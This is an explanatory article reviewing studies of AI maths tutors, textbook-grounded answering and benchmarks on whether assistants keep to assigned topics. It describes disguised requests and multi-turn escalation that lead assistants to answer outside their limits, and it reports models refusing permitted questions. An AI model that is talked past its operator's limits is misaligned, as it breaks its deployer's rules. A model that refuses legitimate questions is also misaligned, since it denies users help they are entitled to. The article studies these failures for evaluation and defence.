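| GPT Base, difference from control | +0.137 (48% higher) | −0.054 (17% lower) |
| GPT Tutor, difference from control | +0.361 (127% higher) | −0.004 (1% lower) |

Students using GPT Tutor scored more than twice as high as the control group in practice and about the same on the exam. These estimates suggest that a teaching limit with supplied solutions removed more than 90% of the harm measured with GPT Base. It didn't make students better at mathematics than a textbook did, and *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) rightly warns against reading the result as a learning gain.

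Students misjudged how both tutors affected them, so a questionnaire would have given misleading results. Those with GPT Base did not report learning less than the control group, although they had learned less. Those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam, but they had not.

The harm from GPT Base is less certain than the 17% suggests. The main comparison includes 2,848 sets of student scores but rests on only 44 classes, because the researchers assigned whole classes to each version. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, reproduced the published estimates from the original data and applied statistical corrections for small numbers of classes. The practice gains held up easily. For the exam, the 95% interval for GPT Base's effect ran from −0.124 to 0.015, which includes zero. The gap of 0.050 between GPT Tutor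 and GPT Base was also compatible with zero.

In six of the 13 GPT Base classes, the teacher had no class in another group, so it is hard to separate the assistant's effect from the teacher's. When Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues left out the adjustment for teachers, the exam loss shrank from 0.054 to 0.020.

The best single estimate is still a loss, and the published loss held up in the original team's alternative analyses. But the claim that the plain assistant harmed learning and the prompt prevented it is only a plausible finding from one school. The exam also came minutes after the practice, so nobody knows what the students remembered a month later.

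### What the students typed

The researchers sent GPT Base "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, and it answered correctly 51% of the time. It used a wrong method in 42% of its answers and made an arithmetic error in 8%. Current models are far more accurate on similar school problems.

There is little evidence that GPT Base's errors explain the exam results by teaching students wrong methods. When it used a wrong method in practice, there was no detectable effect on the matching exam problem, though arithmetic slips showed a weak sign of one. Errors did affect practice scores. The researchers' model implies that students using GPT Base scored about 0.36 above the control group on a problem it always solved correctly, and about 0.09 below on one where it always used a wrong method. Arithmetic slips lowered practice scores about as much as wrong methods did,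 although students should have found them easier to spot. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students were mostly copying.

The chat logs fit that explanation. The researchers grouped the first message each student sent about each problem:

| First message | GPT Base, session 1 | GPT Base, session 4 | GPT Tutor, session 1 | GPT Tutor, session 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted the question | 38% | 26% | 31% | 13% |
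| Asked for the answer | 29% | 36% | 6% | not in top three |
| Offered an answer of their own | not in top three | not in top three | 27% | 24% |
| Asked for help | 8% | 9% | not in top three | 22% |

Students with GPT Tutor also sent more messages and spent about two minutes longer in the chat per session than students with GPT Base, who averaged 15.5 minutes. Asking for the answer presumably didn't help them much, so they tried other things.

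Some of this engagement may have been superficial. Students usually asked for help with a stock sentence, which the researchers labelled a template. The prompt also required the model to tell students whether an answer was right, so a student could type guesses until one was correct. A message such as "is f(0) = 6" counts as an attempted answer whether or not the student had worked it out. Guessing would raise practice scores without teaching much, which is one possible reason why students using GPT Tutor made large gains in practice but none on the exam.

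### Limits the trial didn't measure

The published analysis of the logs covers only what students typed. The researchers stored GPT Tutor's replies but don't report how often they contained a full solution. They write that GPT-4 would "typically" avoid giving the solution, and illustrate this with a hypothetical exchange. The change in students' behaviour is decent indirect evidence that the limit held most of the time, but it doesn't rule out GPT Tutor giving a solution away one time in twenty.

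The trial also didn't test whether a determined student could get around the prompt. The prompt told the model to ignore role play and attempts to override its instructions. Some teenagers surely tried both, since practice marks counted towards their grades, but the paper doesn't report how those attempts went. The exam results are averages over whole classes, so they would look much the same if a few students in each class had succeeded.

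The study also doesn't show how often GPT Tutor would refuse off-topic questions, such as ones about football. Students had a list of problems to finish, a teacher and a member of staff were in the room, and nobody reports sending the tutor an off-topic question.

GPT Tutor had both the correct solutions and instructions to withhold them, while GPT Base had neither, so comparing the two can't separate the effects of these differences. That would take two more groups. One would use a plain assistant with the correct solutions in its prompt, which would give students reliable answers to copy. The other would use a tutor that gives hints but has no solutions, so its hints would come from a model that was wrong about half the time. Without those groups, the study provides weaker evidence for the effect of withholding solutions than for the combined effect of both differences. *Toward Measuring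 AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) says the result suggests, but does not establish, that the design of the interaction can reduce the harm.

GPT Tutor's students received every reply unedited, but in a later British trial human tutors checked each reply first. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) describes how expert tutors supervised a model trained for teaching in chats with pupils at five secondary schools. The tutors revised each draft until they would have been happy to send it themselves. They approved 76.4% of drafts with no more than a character or two changed. Almost a quarter needed more editing, but this isn't a rate of leaked solutions, because an edit might have fixed the tone or the mathematics.

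### The Harvard physics trial

Gregory Kestin and colleagues at Harvard University also gave an AI tutor prepared solutions, and their students did learn more. Their 2025 paper, *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning*, compared the tutor with introductory physics lessons in which students solve problems together and get feedback from the teacher. Liang's *AI tutoring outperforms active learning* reports that the trial's 194 students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time.

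The tutor's prompts contained step-by-step answers, and Kestin also supplied the feedback notes prepared for the class, according to The Hechinger Report. The prompts instructed the model to give one step at a time and to encourage students to try for themselves before it revealed the answer. This limit is looser than GPT Tutor's because the model was supposed to reveal the answer eventually.

The two trials don't contradict each other. Kestin's trial compared the tutor with a class and had no group using a plain assistant, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the teaching limit. The lessons also differed, and a tutor that explains well has more to offer students who haven't yet had an explanation. The Turkish students were reviewing topics they had already met, whereas the Harvard Gazette (2024) reports that Kestin's team sees the advantage in using the tutor as a first introduction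 to difficult material.

### Trials from 2026

A more accurate model doesn't seem to fix the problem with plain assistants. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran experiments that included fraction problems with a GPT-5 assistant. When they took the assistant away, people who had used it gave up sooner and did worse than those who had worked without it. Those who had asked for hints did better afterwards than those who had asked for answers, but they chose hints themselves and may have been more motivated to begin with.

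However, Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that an ordinary chatbot can help. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it. About half were allowed to use AI, and they scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than the rest on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, and 0.21 higher a week later. Only 9% of the AI users relied on ChatGPT only to do the work for them, and most used it to explain things, whereas the Turkish students with GPT Base mostly wanted answers. A teaching limit probably matters most for students who would otherwise copy, and a school can't assume that it has few of them.

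Contractor and Reyes also looked for experiments that steered learners towards different uses of the same AI tool, and found six. In four of them, steering students away from just taking answers raised later scores. One of the four is the Turkish trial, where the gap between GPT Tutor and GPT Base was 0.18 standard deviations, but the reanalysis couldn't distinguish that gap from zero. The other three used different methods, such as requiring students to take notes. In one of the two exceptions, students gained no more knowledge from a tutor designed to guide them step by step than from ChatGPT.

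School trials of newer systems have mostly addressed other questions. In Sierra Leone, 48 mathematics classes took part in a trial of Guided Learning, a tutoring feature of Google's Gemini. Contractor and Reyes report that the classes that used it in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on a test without AI. This is encouraging for AI tutoring in real classrooms, but the trial compared the tutor with ordinary lessons, as at Harvard. In Taiwan, Chung, Zhang and colleagues gave all students the same tutor and varied only the order of the problems (*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*).

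*Learning to Prompt* (Chang, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) did vary the prompt. In March and April 2026, it assigned 359 Dutch high-school students either to a fixed tutoring prompt written by experts or to a system that picked one of 20 teaching styles to suit the subject. Students went on to a formal exercise in 19.1% of conversations when the system used its preferred style, against 19.6% with the fixed prompt. The rate was 28.1% when the system chose more randomly among the styles, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Every prompt was a tutoring prompt, so the study compares ways of teaching and has no group that could simply ask for the answer.

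## Answering mathematics questions from an approved textbook

GPT Tutor's prompt set no source limit, but many schools would rather have answers that follow the course textbook, so that students meet the same definitions and methods in the chat as in class. The usual method is retrieval. *LPITutor* (Liu et al., 2025) describes a GPT-3.5 tutor built this way and states that retrieving course material "ensures factual grounding". That claim is too strong, because how closely an answer follows a passage depends on the prompt and on how well the passage fits the question.

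In *Retrieval-augmented Generation to Improve Math Question-Answering*, Levonian, Li and colleagues (2023) varied the prompt. They worked with the developers of Rori, a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp for students in Sierra Leone, Liberia, Ghana and Rwanda. They used *Prealgebra*, an open textbook from OpenStax, as their knowledge base and divided it into sub-sections with a median length of 185 tokens.

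The questions came from Math Nation, an online board where students ask for help. The researchers sampled 554 posts and kept 51 that asked about a fact or a concept, such as "what is monomial" and "How do I multiply fractions???????". For each question, software retrieved the textbook sub-section whose embedding was closest to the question's, and GPT-3.5 wrote the answers.

### One question under four prompts

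Suppose the software retrieves a section that gives the rule for multiplying fractions and works through 3/4 × 1/5. The replies below are invented, but the instructions come from the study.

| Prompt | Instruction about the textbook section | A reply it might produce |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | None, and the model doesn't receive the section | "Multiply the tops, then the bottoms. Half of 3/4 of a loaf is 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 of the loaf." |
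| Low guidance | Its examples and language may help, but only if relevant | "Multiply the numerators, then the denominators, so 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. Think of taking half of three quarters of a loaf." |
| High guidance | Use its examples and language | "Multiply the numerators and multiply the denominators. For example, 3/4 × 1/5 = 3/20." |
| Information retrieval | Repeat the question, then the most relevant paragraph in full | The book's paragraph, word for word |

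The high-guidance reply matches the lesson best, but it no longer mentions the loaf and doesn't help a student who wonders why the answer is smaller than either fraction. The copied paragraph can contain only material the school has approved, but it doesn't take the student into account.

The prompts differ more when the search returns the wrong section, such as one on simplifying fractions. The low-guidance prompt lets the model ignore that section, while the high-guidance prompt pushes the model to work it into the answer.

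Even the high-guidance prompt didn't forbid other material, so it was looser than the RockStartIT prompt, which included a rule to use only the knowledge base.

### Measuring groundedness

Groundedness is the degree to which an answer agrees with the retrieved passage. Levonian and colleagues first measured it automatically in three ways. One counts the words an answer shares with the passage, and the other two use small language models to compare meaning. Scores rose as the prompts told the model to follow the passage more closely. On the word-level measures, the prompt that had the model copy a paragraph scored highest, so a high score doesn't mean an answer is good.

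Nine educators and designers of educational technology then ranked the replies from the first three prompts and judged whether each reply, or a paraphrase of it, appeared in the section. They preferred the low-guidance replies, and their rankings of the no-guidance and high-guidance replies did not differ significantly. The high-guidance replies seemed more grounded to them, but they did not like those replies better for it.

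More surprisingly, raters did not judge low-guidance replies to be significantly more grounded than no-guidance ones, even though the model wrote the latter without access to the textbook. In elementary mathematics, a correct answer will agree with almost any correct textbook, whether or not the model used it.

The measurements were also noisy. The nine people's groundedness ratings agreed at 0.35, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The automatic scores had correlations of 0.33 to 0.52 with those ratings.

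Three of the researchers also rated how relevant each retrieved section was. By their average ratings, 17 of the 51 sections contained at least part of an answer, 19 were on the right topic but didn't answer the question, and 15 were less relevant. Answers tended to be more grounded when the section was more relevant (a correlation of 0.56), but relevance didn't predict which answers people preferred. The study therefore doesn't establish why people preferred the low-guidance answers.

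### When the passage answers the question

Unlike SCHOLAR, a language model can go beyond the facts it is given, so it may add claims of its own even when a passage contains the whole answer. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, gave models short reference texts and three-part questions. In one question, a student asks an admissions assistant whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English score is required and whether an average of 70% is enough. When the prompt only introduced the text as reference material, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B added an unsupported claim to about a quarter of the parts that the text answered.

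Mohammadi then gave the models a short instruction to answer only from the material and to admit when it didn't cover something. The added claims fell to 2% for Claude and 8% for Llama, according to the language model that scored the replies. Most of the remaining claims made the source sound firmer than it was. For example, "most programmes require a score of 6.5" might become "the required score is 6.5". A student with a 6.0 might then not apply to a programme that would have accepted that score.

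Models can also decline a question that the passage answers. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 did this in 25.9% of cases and Llama 3.1 8B in 21.3%. These are no longer leading models, and rates differed a lot between models, so a school would have to measure the rate for the model it uses.

### When the passage is related but not enough

Without the short instruction, Claude made an unsupported claim in 71% of the parts of Mohammadi's questions that the text didn't cover, and Llama did so in 90%. With the instruction, these rates fell to 0% for Claude and 6% for Llama. Llama also withheld an answer on 7% of the parts that the text did cover, while Claude withheld none. This was a pilot with 30 cases, all written by one person, but the result fits Fasolino's finding that a Llama model given irrelevant passages declined to answer every time.

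Models decline to answer less often when a passage comes closer to giving the answer. *CLADE* (2026) compared pages that said nothing about the answer with pages that gave only its broader category, such as "bacterial pneumonia" when the answer was a specific type of bacterial pneumonia. Qwen2.5-7B declined 83.8% of the time with the uninformative page but 55.3% with the category, when it otherwise mostly guessed. OLMo 2's rate fell from 45.0% to 18.1%, and Granite's from 75.0% to 43.3%. The questions were multiple choice, which probably encourages guessing. In a smaller test with free-text answers, between 17.5% and 45.0% of replies gave only the category, which the page supported.

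A passage can also be true and specific but about the wrong thing. *MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 959 multiple-choice questions. One type asks for a state's minimum wage on a given date. For a question about California on 1 January 2015, the out-of-scope passage correctly gives the wage for 1 January 2016. One of the options is always "Insufficient information".

The researchers looked only at questions that each model answered correctly without any passage. They then added the out-of-scope passage, which made a true statement about something else. The six models switched to the passage's answer, which was wrong for the question, in 29.3% of cases on average. OLMo 2 13B switched in 72.8% of cases, and the other five models averaged 20.6%.

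Wang and colleagues also asked the models, in a separate request, whether each passage applied to the question. The models correctly judged out-of-scope passages inapplicable only 62.4% of the time, although every passage stated its date, place or subject. They still chose a passage's wrong answer 20.3% of the time when they had judged the passage inapplicable, compared with 66.1% when they had judged it applicable. A model may have noticed the mismatch in one request and missed it in the other.

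All six were open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and they answered without reasoning first. Stronger models will probably do better, though *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) describes a similar problem in frontier models. When a question lacks information needed to solve it, these models may note in their reasoning that the information is missing and still give a definite answer.

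Searching a textbook often returns sections that are on the right topic but don't answer the question, because neighbouring sections use the same words for different things. In Levonian and colleagues' study, this was true of over a third of the retrieved sections. Many school mathematics questions also seem answerable from general knowledge alone. *LIT-RAGBench* found that models mostly declined to answer when a passage was incomplete, but often answered ambiguous questions when general knowledge seemed sufficient.

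### When the passage contradicts the model's training

A school can have good reasons to want answers that follow the approved textbook. For example, mathematicians disagree about whether zero is a natural number, and a student's marks may depend on the textbook's convention.

Jain, Cui and Chen (2025), in *Aligning LLMs for the Classroom with Knowledge-Based Retrieval*, tested whether a model would follow a textbook that contradicted its training. They used 3,005 multiple-choice questions on five school textbooks in which other researchers had changed some facts. One change, for example, replaced infrared with ultraviolet as the light that night-vision goggles detect. The prompt described the source as authoritative and correct, and instructed GPT-4.1 Mini to always trust the source over its training.

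The model mostly followed the source, even where its facts had been altered. Accuracy was high with three search methods when the searchable text was a single passage of about 315 words or an extract of about 9,500. With a whole textbook of 146,000 words or more, accuracy clearly depended on the search method, and the best one first organised the book into a network of linked facts. This suggests that finding the altered fact was harder than getting the model to accept it. However, the researchers didn't run the test without the instruction to trust the source, so the results don't show how much that instruction contributed.

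MisleadQA also included false passages, such as one giving the 2016 wage as the wage for 2015. When given only a false passage, the models gave its answer in 75.4% of cases, even though they had answered correctly without it. When the researchers also supplied a correct passage, the rate was 3.9% if the correct passage came first and 38.1% if the false one did. A course with an old and a new edition of the same handout in its knowledge base could easily produce such conflicting passages.

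Following a false passage is a failure in some tasks but not in others. Jain and colleagues scored the altered fact as correct, while Wang and colleagues scored it as incorrect. If a model is instructed to answer strictly from the textbook, repeating a misprint is consistent with that instruction.

In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) instructed three small models to answer only from the passages provided and to decline if the passages didn't contain enough information. Some passages were altered to give a false answer. For example, one identified Tami Lynn as the singer of "I'm Gonna Run Away from You", and Setiawan replaced her name with Anne Archer's. The models answered at most about 1% of the time when the answer was missing, but 41.6% of the time when the passage gave a false one, and 63% of those answers repeated the substituted name.

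Setiawan counts every answer a model gives when the passage is false as an error. But the prompt restricted the models to the passages, and the passages did contain an answer. To decline, a model would have needed outside knowledge, which the prompt excluded and the models usually lacked, since they could answer only 12% of the questions without passages. The result is better evidence that a model restricted to a source repeats the source's errors than that the models failed to follow the prompt.

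Wang and colleagues repeated their test with explicit instructions to use only applicable passages, not to correct them from outside knowledge, and to decline to answer if applicable passages were missing or contradicted each other.

| Passages supplied | Response the instruction requires | Without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| True but out of scope | Decline | 12.2% | 77.9% |
| False | Give the passage's wrong answer | 75.4% | 69.4% |
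| Correct | Give the correct answer | 98.7% | 91.3% |
| False and correct together | Decline | 1.7% | 44.5% |

The instruction mostly had the effect a school would want when passages were out of scope, but it lowered performance by about 7 percentage points when the models had exactly the right passage. It also made the models slightly less likely to follow a false passage, so they weren't applying the instruction consistently.

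### Checking an answer after the model writes it

Since the prompt can't guarantee adherence, a school might check each answer before or after students see it. The standard method splits the answer into separate claims and has a language model look for support for each one in the passages. RAGAS, a widely used set of such measures, calls the result faithfulness:

faithfulness = supported claims ÷ all claims

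*Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)* (2026) describes a course tutor whose developers rely mainly on RAGAS to compare its performance across courses.

The low-guidance reply about fractions makes roughly three claims. The book supports one of them, the rule about numerators and denominators. It doesn't contain 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, although that follows from the rule, and it doesn't mention that multiplying by a half means taking half of something. A strict checker would therefore score the reply 1/3, even though it is correct and helpful.

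Mohammadi found this kind of error when RAGAS gave all 20 replies in one comparison a score below 1, including five that Mohammadi had judged free of unsupported claims. RAGAS counted advice, arithmetic on figures from the text and even "I don't have that information" as unsupported, so an assistant that obeyed its source limit by declining to answer would have lost marks.

Models used as checkers also miss added claims. Mohammadi had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge whether replies to covered questions contained an added claim, then had the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 judge the same replies. Under the strict instruction, the share of replies judged to contain one rose from 2% to 17% for Claude and from 8% to 19% for Llama. Most of the claims the weaker judge missed were probably strengthened versions of the original, such as "programmes" for "most programmes". Without the instruction, the weaker judge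 rated Claude's replies as better than Llama's, and the stronger one found no difference.

Human labels are also an imperfect standard here. Mohammadi labelled samples of 30 parts without seeing the judge's verdicts, and in the last round agreed with the stronger judge on 22. Mohammadi later decided some disagreements were human mistakes, such as flagging a close paraphrase as an added claim. For both Mohammadi and the judge, it was easy to tell whether a reply answered a question but hard to tell whether it slightly overstated the source.

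Another likely error is an answer that matches the wrong passage. If an assistant gives California's 2016 wage in answer to a question about 2015, the number is in the retrieved text, so a checker has to detect that the year is different. The models in MisleadQA often failed to do this, even when asked about it directly.

None of these checks can detect an error in the source. Setiawan tried two other checks that could sometimes catch a false passage. The first prompts the model with the same question without any passages and withholds the answer if the two replies conflict. It cut answers based on false passages from 41.6% to 13.3%, but it also withheld half of the correct answers based on good passages. The second uses a separate model to test whether any passage contradicts the reply given from memory. It did about as well on false passages (14.0%) and withheld fewer correct answers (31%),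 but it can't catch an error that appears in both the passage and the reply from memory.

Both checks rely on the model's own memory, which a source limit is supposed to exclude. A school could still run similar checks on its course files before term and have a teacher review the conflicts. That would find some misprints without withholding anything from students.

### Does strict adherence make a worse tutor?

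In the version of the textbook study presented at the 2024 Educational Data Mining conference, Henkel, Levonian and colleagues argue that a teacher who repeats the textbook word for word will probably explain badly. Students' questions often reveal that they lack earlier knowledge needed for the current section. A good answer fills that gap at the student's level, with whatever example helps.

The argument is convincing when applied to explanations. For the even-number exercise, a tutor could point out that an even number of socks can be sorted into pairs with none left over, but a strict source limit rules out this example unless the course file mentions it.

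Strictness also reduced accuracy in Fasolino's test, where the Llama model was about six percentage points less accurate with the passages its search found than with no passages. With the passages, it missed eight questions that it could answer from memory, including the one about Kaepernick's team. The two conditions needed different instructions, so the comparison is only approximate.

The evidence on preference is weaker. Nine adults ranked single replies from GPT-3.5, no students took part, and the study didn't measure learning, so it doesn't show on its own that a looser prompt makes a better tutor. People can prefer an explanation that teaches them less, and the students in the Turkish trial misjudged how both versions of GPT-4 had affected them.

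A school could instead require definitions, methods and facts to come from the book but let the model supply its own examples and analogies. None of these experiments tested this rule. The low-guidance prompt came close for examples, but it didn't forbid new methods.

Such a rule would be hard to enforce because analogies also contain claims. "Multiplication is repeated addition" is a familiar way to explain 3 × 4, but it is confusing when applied to 1/2 × 3/4. A checker would have to decide whether a sentence only illustrates the book's method or introduces another, which is at least as difficult as noticing that the word "most" has been dropped.

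Teachers can avoid part of the problem by writing good analogies into the course files, where even a strict assistant can use them. They would have to anticipate what students find confusing, much as developers of cognitive tutors had to anticipate students' mistakes. But a missing analogy does less harm than a missing rule did in those tutors, because the assistant can still give the book's explanation.

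## Tests of whether assistants refuse questions outside their job

Neither the RockStartIT study nor the Turkish trial reports how often its tutor declined off-topic questions. Two benchmarks measure how well models stay within assigned topics, though most of the assistants they describe work for businesses rather than schools.

### Twenty-one assistants and three kinds of question

For *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) wrote system prompts for 21 imaginary assistants with narrow jobs. BankHelper explains how to activate a bank card, EnrollBot guides students through university applications, and LinguaBuddy gives conversation practice in a foreign language. These prompts are far more thorough than the RockStartIT Tutor's 145-word prompt. They list what the assistant should and shouldn't do, warn it about attempts to override its rules, supply a sentence for declining, and give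 examples of good replies. LinguaBuddy's prompt also forbids giving students the answers to homework.

Each assistant received three kinds of question:

| Kind | Source | Number in English | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted | ChatGPT-5 wrote them, and three people agreed that each one belonged to the assistant's job | 50 per assistant | Answer |
| Plainly out of scope | MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects | 3,351, the same for every assistant | Decline |
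| Disguised | A Llama 70B model rewrote each out-of-scope question to suit each assistant | 3,351 per assistant | Decline |

A disguised request surrounds the original question with details of the assistant's work, so that answering it looks like part of the job. Another model compared the disguised requests with the original questions and judged that about 98.5% kept the same meaning. Including Chinese and Hindi versions, the benchmark has 211,113 disguised requests.

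A small model checked each MMLU question against the prompt of one randomly chosen assistant, but all 21 assistants then received the question. A nutrition question is unrelated to bank cards but may be quite close to the job of CareCompanion, which helps patients between medical visits. Some answers recorded as failures may therefore be reasonable.

### One score for two errors

Lei and colleagues combine the results into one score. Let *A* be the in-scope acceptance rate, *D* the refusal rate for plainly out-of-scope questions, and *X* the refusal rate for disguised requests. The out-of-scope refusal rate *R* is the average of the last two, and the score *S* is the harmonic mean of *A* and *R*:

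*R* = (*D* + *X*) / 2

*S* = 2*AR* / (*A* + *R*)

For Llama 3.3 70B, *A* was 99.62%, *D* was 69.73% and *X* was 4.21%. This makes *R* 36.97%, and the score is 2 × 99.62 × 36.97 / (99.62 + 36.97) = 53.93. An ordinary average of *A* and *R* would be 68.30. The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower of the two rates, so a high *A* can't make up for a low *R*. An assistant that refuses every question or answers every question scores 0.

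These are some of the English results, in per cent except for the score:

| Model | Permitted questions answered | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised requests refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.81 | 95.14 | 95.24 | 97.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.76 | 99.90 | 99.19 | 97.09 |
| GPT-5 | 99.05 | 98.38 | 63.35 | 89.04 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.14 | 99.91 | 76.44 | 79.96 |
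| Qwen-3 235B | 99.05 | 99.32 | 28.70 | 77.77 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.76 | 97.62 | 92.68 | 77.07 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.62 | 69.73 | 4.21 | 53.93 |

A school cannot tell from the score alone whether a model answers too many questions or refuses too many. Qwen-3 235B and GPT-4o mini have almost the same score, but Qwen answered most disguised requests, while GPT-4o mini refused more than a third of the questions it was supposed to answer.

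Llama also did poorly on undisguised off-topic questions, answering about 30% of them even though the prompt forbade this in several places.

Models usually refused disguised questions less often than plain ones, but Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 77.96% of the disguised questions and only 7.90% of the plain ones. Perhaps it treated short quiz questions as harmless and elaborate disguises as suspicious, but the benchmark doesn't test this.

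The high scores of Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro show that a system prompt can enforce a topic limit well, even against these disguised requests. But Lei and colleagues got a Claude Opus assistant and a ChatGPT-5 assistant to answer a coding question outside their jobs by using a further transformation, which they don't disclose.

A student who disguises an off-topic question to get it answered may also get a less accurate answer. When the researchers disguised MMLU questions as banking tasks, the accuracy of five open models fell by 12 to 14 percentage points. Llama's fell from 83.5% to 71.3%.

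### Languages, reasoning and the length of the prompt

Many models refused disguised requests more often in Chinese and Hindi than in English. Qwen-3 235B refused 28.70% in English, 39.62% in Chinese and 61.57% in Hindi. The researchers translated the disguised requests from English, which may have made the disguises less convincing. Mistral also became less useful in Hindi, where it answered only 48.95% of permitted questions. The tests in Chinese and Hindi didn't include closed models such as GPT-5, so a school whose students write in several languages would have to test those models itself.

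Letting a model reason before it answers had mixed effects. Qwen-3 14B's English score fell from 71.89 to 49.39 with reasoning switched on, while Qwen-3 30B's rose from 65.10 to 88.64. Lei and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more vulnerable, perhaps because it leads them to accept a disguised question. Most of the Qwen results fit that conclusion, but the two models that improved were the only two for which the researchers used separately released reasoning versions, so the effect may depend on how the developer trained the model to reason.

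The researchers also built up the system prompts one section at a time. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Sections in the prompt | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction only | 18.38% | 0.17% |
| Plus the main role and permitted tasks | 19.62% | 0.19% |
| Plus forbidden tasks | 32.55% | 0.53% |
| Plus rules against overriding the prompt | 73.45% | 1.74% |
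| Plus a sentence for declining | 84.64% | 5.00% |
| Plus examples and a summary (the full prompt) | 70.69% | 4.00% |

Telling the model what to refuse and how to refuse it had a large effect on refusals, while describing the assistant's job in more detail had almost no effect. This suggests that short prompts like the one published for the RockStartIT Tutor may work poorly, because it limits answers to relevant questions but doesn't tell the model how to handle other questions. Longer prompts were not always better, since then adding examples and a summary made Llama somewhat worse.

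For Mistral, the same additions raised refusals of disguised requests from 6.76% to 76.60% but lowered acceptance of permitted questions from 90.57% to 71.73%. A school that strengthens its prompt after finding an off-topic answer should therefore also retest ordinary course questions.

### After one disguised request succeeds

Lei and colleagues tested what happens when a user keeps asking questions after an assistant has accepted a request it should have refused. They began conversations with a disguised request that the model had previously accepted, then asked another out-of-scope question. They ran this test only on HRHelper, the assistant for questions about payroll, benefits and leave.

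| Model | Plain questions refused, before → after | Disguised requests refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.60% → 52.99% | 68.92% → 2.79% |
| Phi-4 15B | 87.55% → 58.67% | 66.69% → 8.28% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 97.66% → 99.06% | 74.16% → 23.28% |
| Mistral 24B | 99.86% → 99.27% | 92.92% → 29.17% |
| Qwen-3 30B | 99.90% → 80.64% | 94.89% → 69.54% |

The likely reason is that the accepted request and its answer are now in the model's context and serve as an example of how the assistant behaves. For Llama, one accepted request removed much of the protection even against undisguised questions. Mistral and Gemma still refused almost all undisguised questions.

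The table also shows that refusal rates vary widely by assistant. As HRHelper, Llama at first refused 68.92% of disguised requests, but its average across all 21 assistants was 4.21%. A rate measured on a different assistant may be a very poor guide to how the same model will behave with a school's prompt.

Harmless questions at the start of a conversation can have a similar but weaker effect. When permitted banking questions came first, most of the models tested became somewhat more likely to answer an out-of-scope question, although Qwen-3 hardly changed. A student who asks three genuine questions about remainders and then asks for something else creates the same situation.

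If a past mistake makes the next one more likely, the software could start a new conversation whenever a student moves to a new exercise. This would remove any bad example the assistant might follow, but the student would also lose the earlier discussion. The benchmark doesn't test this.

### A reminder after the user's message

The system prompt comes first in the input, and a long message from the user can separate it from the reply. Lei and colleagues therefore tested a reminder that the software added after the user's message. The reminder instructed the model to forget the text above, focus on the system prompt and decide whether to respond. The reply had to begin with "Yes" or "No".

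This raised Llama's English score from 53.93 to 94.99, but other models reacted differently:

| Model and language | Permitted questions answered, before → after | Disguised requests refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, English | 99.62% → 98.29% | 4.21% → 85.43% |
| Qwen-3 30B, English | 84.57% → 86.19% | 23.95% → 96.80% |
| GPT-5, English | 99.05% → 98.19% | 63.35% → 73.36% |
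| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, English | 96.67% → 56.57% | 37.32% → 93.81% |
| Mistral 24B, Chinese | 75.43% → 30.48% | 89.98% → 99.69% |

The change greatly improved Llama and Qwen, with almost no downside. Mistral already refused too many questions in Chinese, and the change made it decline more than two thirds of the legitimate ones.

The experiment didn't test the reminder's two parts separately. One draws attention back to the system prompt, and the other makes the model decide whether to answer before it starts. A model that has to commit to "No" may be less likely to go on to answer. The instruction to forget the text above could also explain some of the unwanted refusals, since that text includes the student's question.

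A second version of the reminder told the model to reduce the request to its shortest form before making the same decision, which should remove the disguise. Llama's refusal rate for disguised requests rose to only 37.09%, but GPT-5's reached 74.52%, slightly higher than with the other reminder. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite still answered 81.93% of permitted questions, a smaller drop than with the other reminder.

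Reminders are easy to try because they don't require retraining the model or building a separate filter. But the same few lines made one assistant much better and another nearly useless, so a school takes a risk if it copies a reminder that worked elsewhere without testing it on its own model, language and questions.

### Higher rates in IH-Benchmark

*IH-Benchmark*, from the security firm HiddenLayer, tests 32 model configurations (models with particular settings, such as the amount of reasoning) and runs each scenario five times. In one group of 90 scenarios, the system prompt limits what the assistant may discuss or what opinions it may express, and the user asks it to break the limit. Some prompts ban a subject, some allow only one subject, and the rest forbid the assistant to recommend competitors or disparage the company.

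On average, the models complied with these limits 93.8% of the time. When the prompt allowed only one subject, as a school's would, they complied 97.1% of the time. Qwen 3 235B had the lowest rate for the whole group, at 72.6%, and Claude Opus 4.7 had 100%.

The benchmark also contains 299 scenarios in which the user's request is compatible with the system prompt. The average pass rate on those was 96.6%, so the models didn't achieve the rates above by refusing everything.

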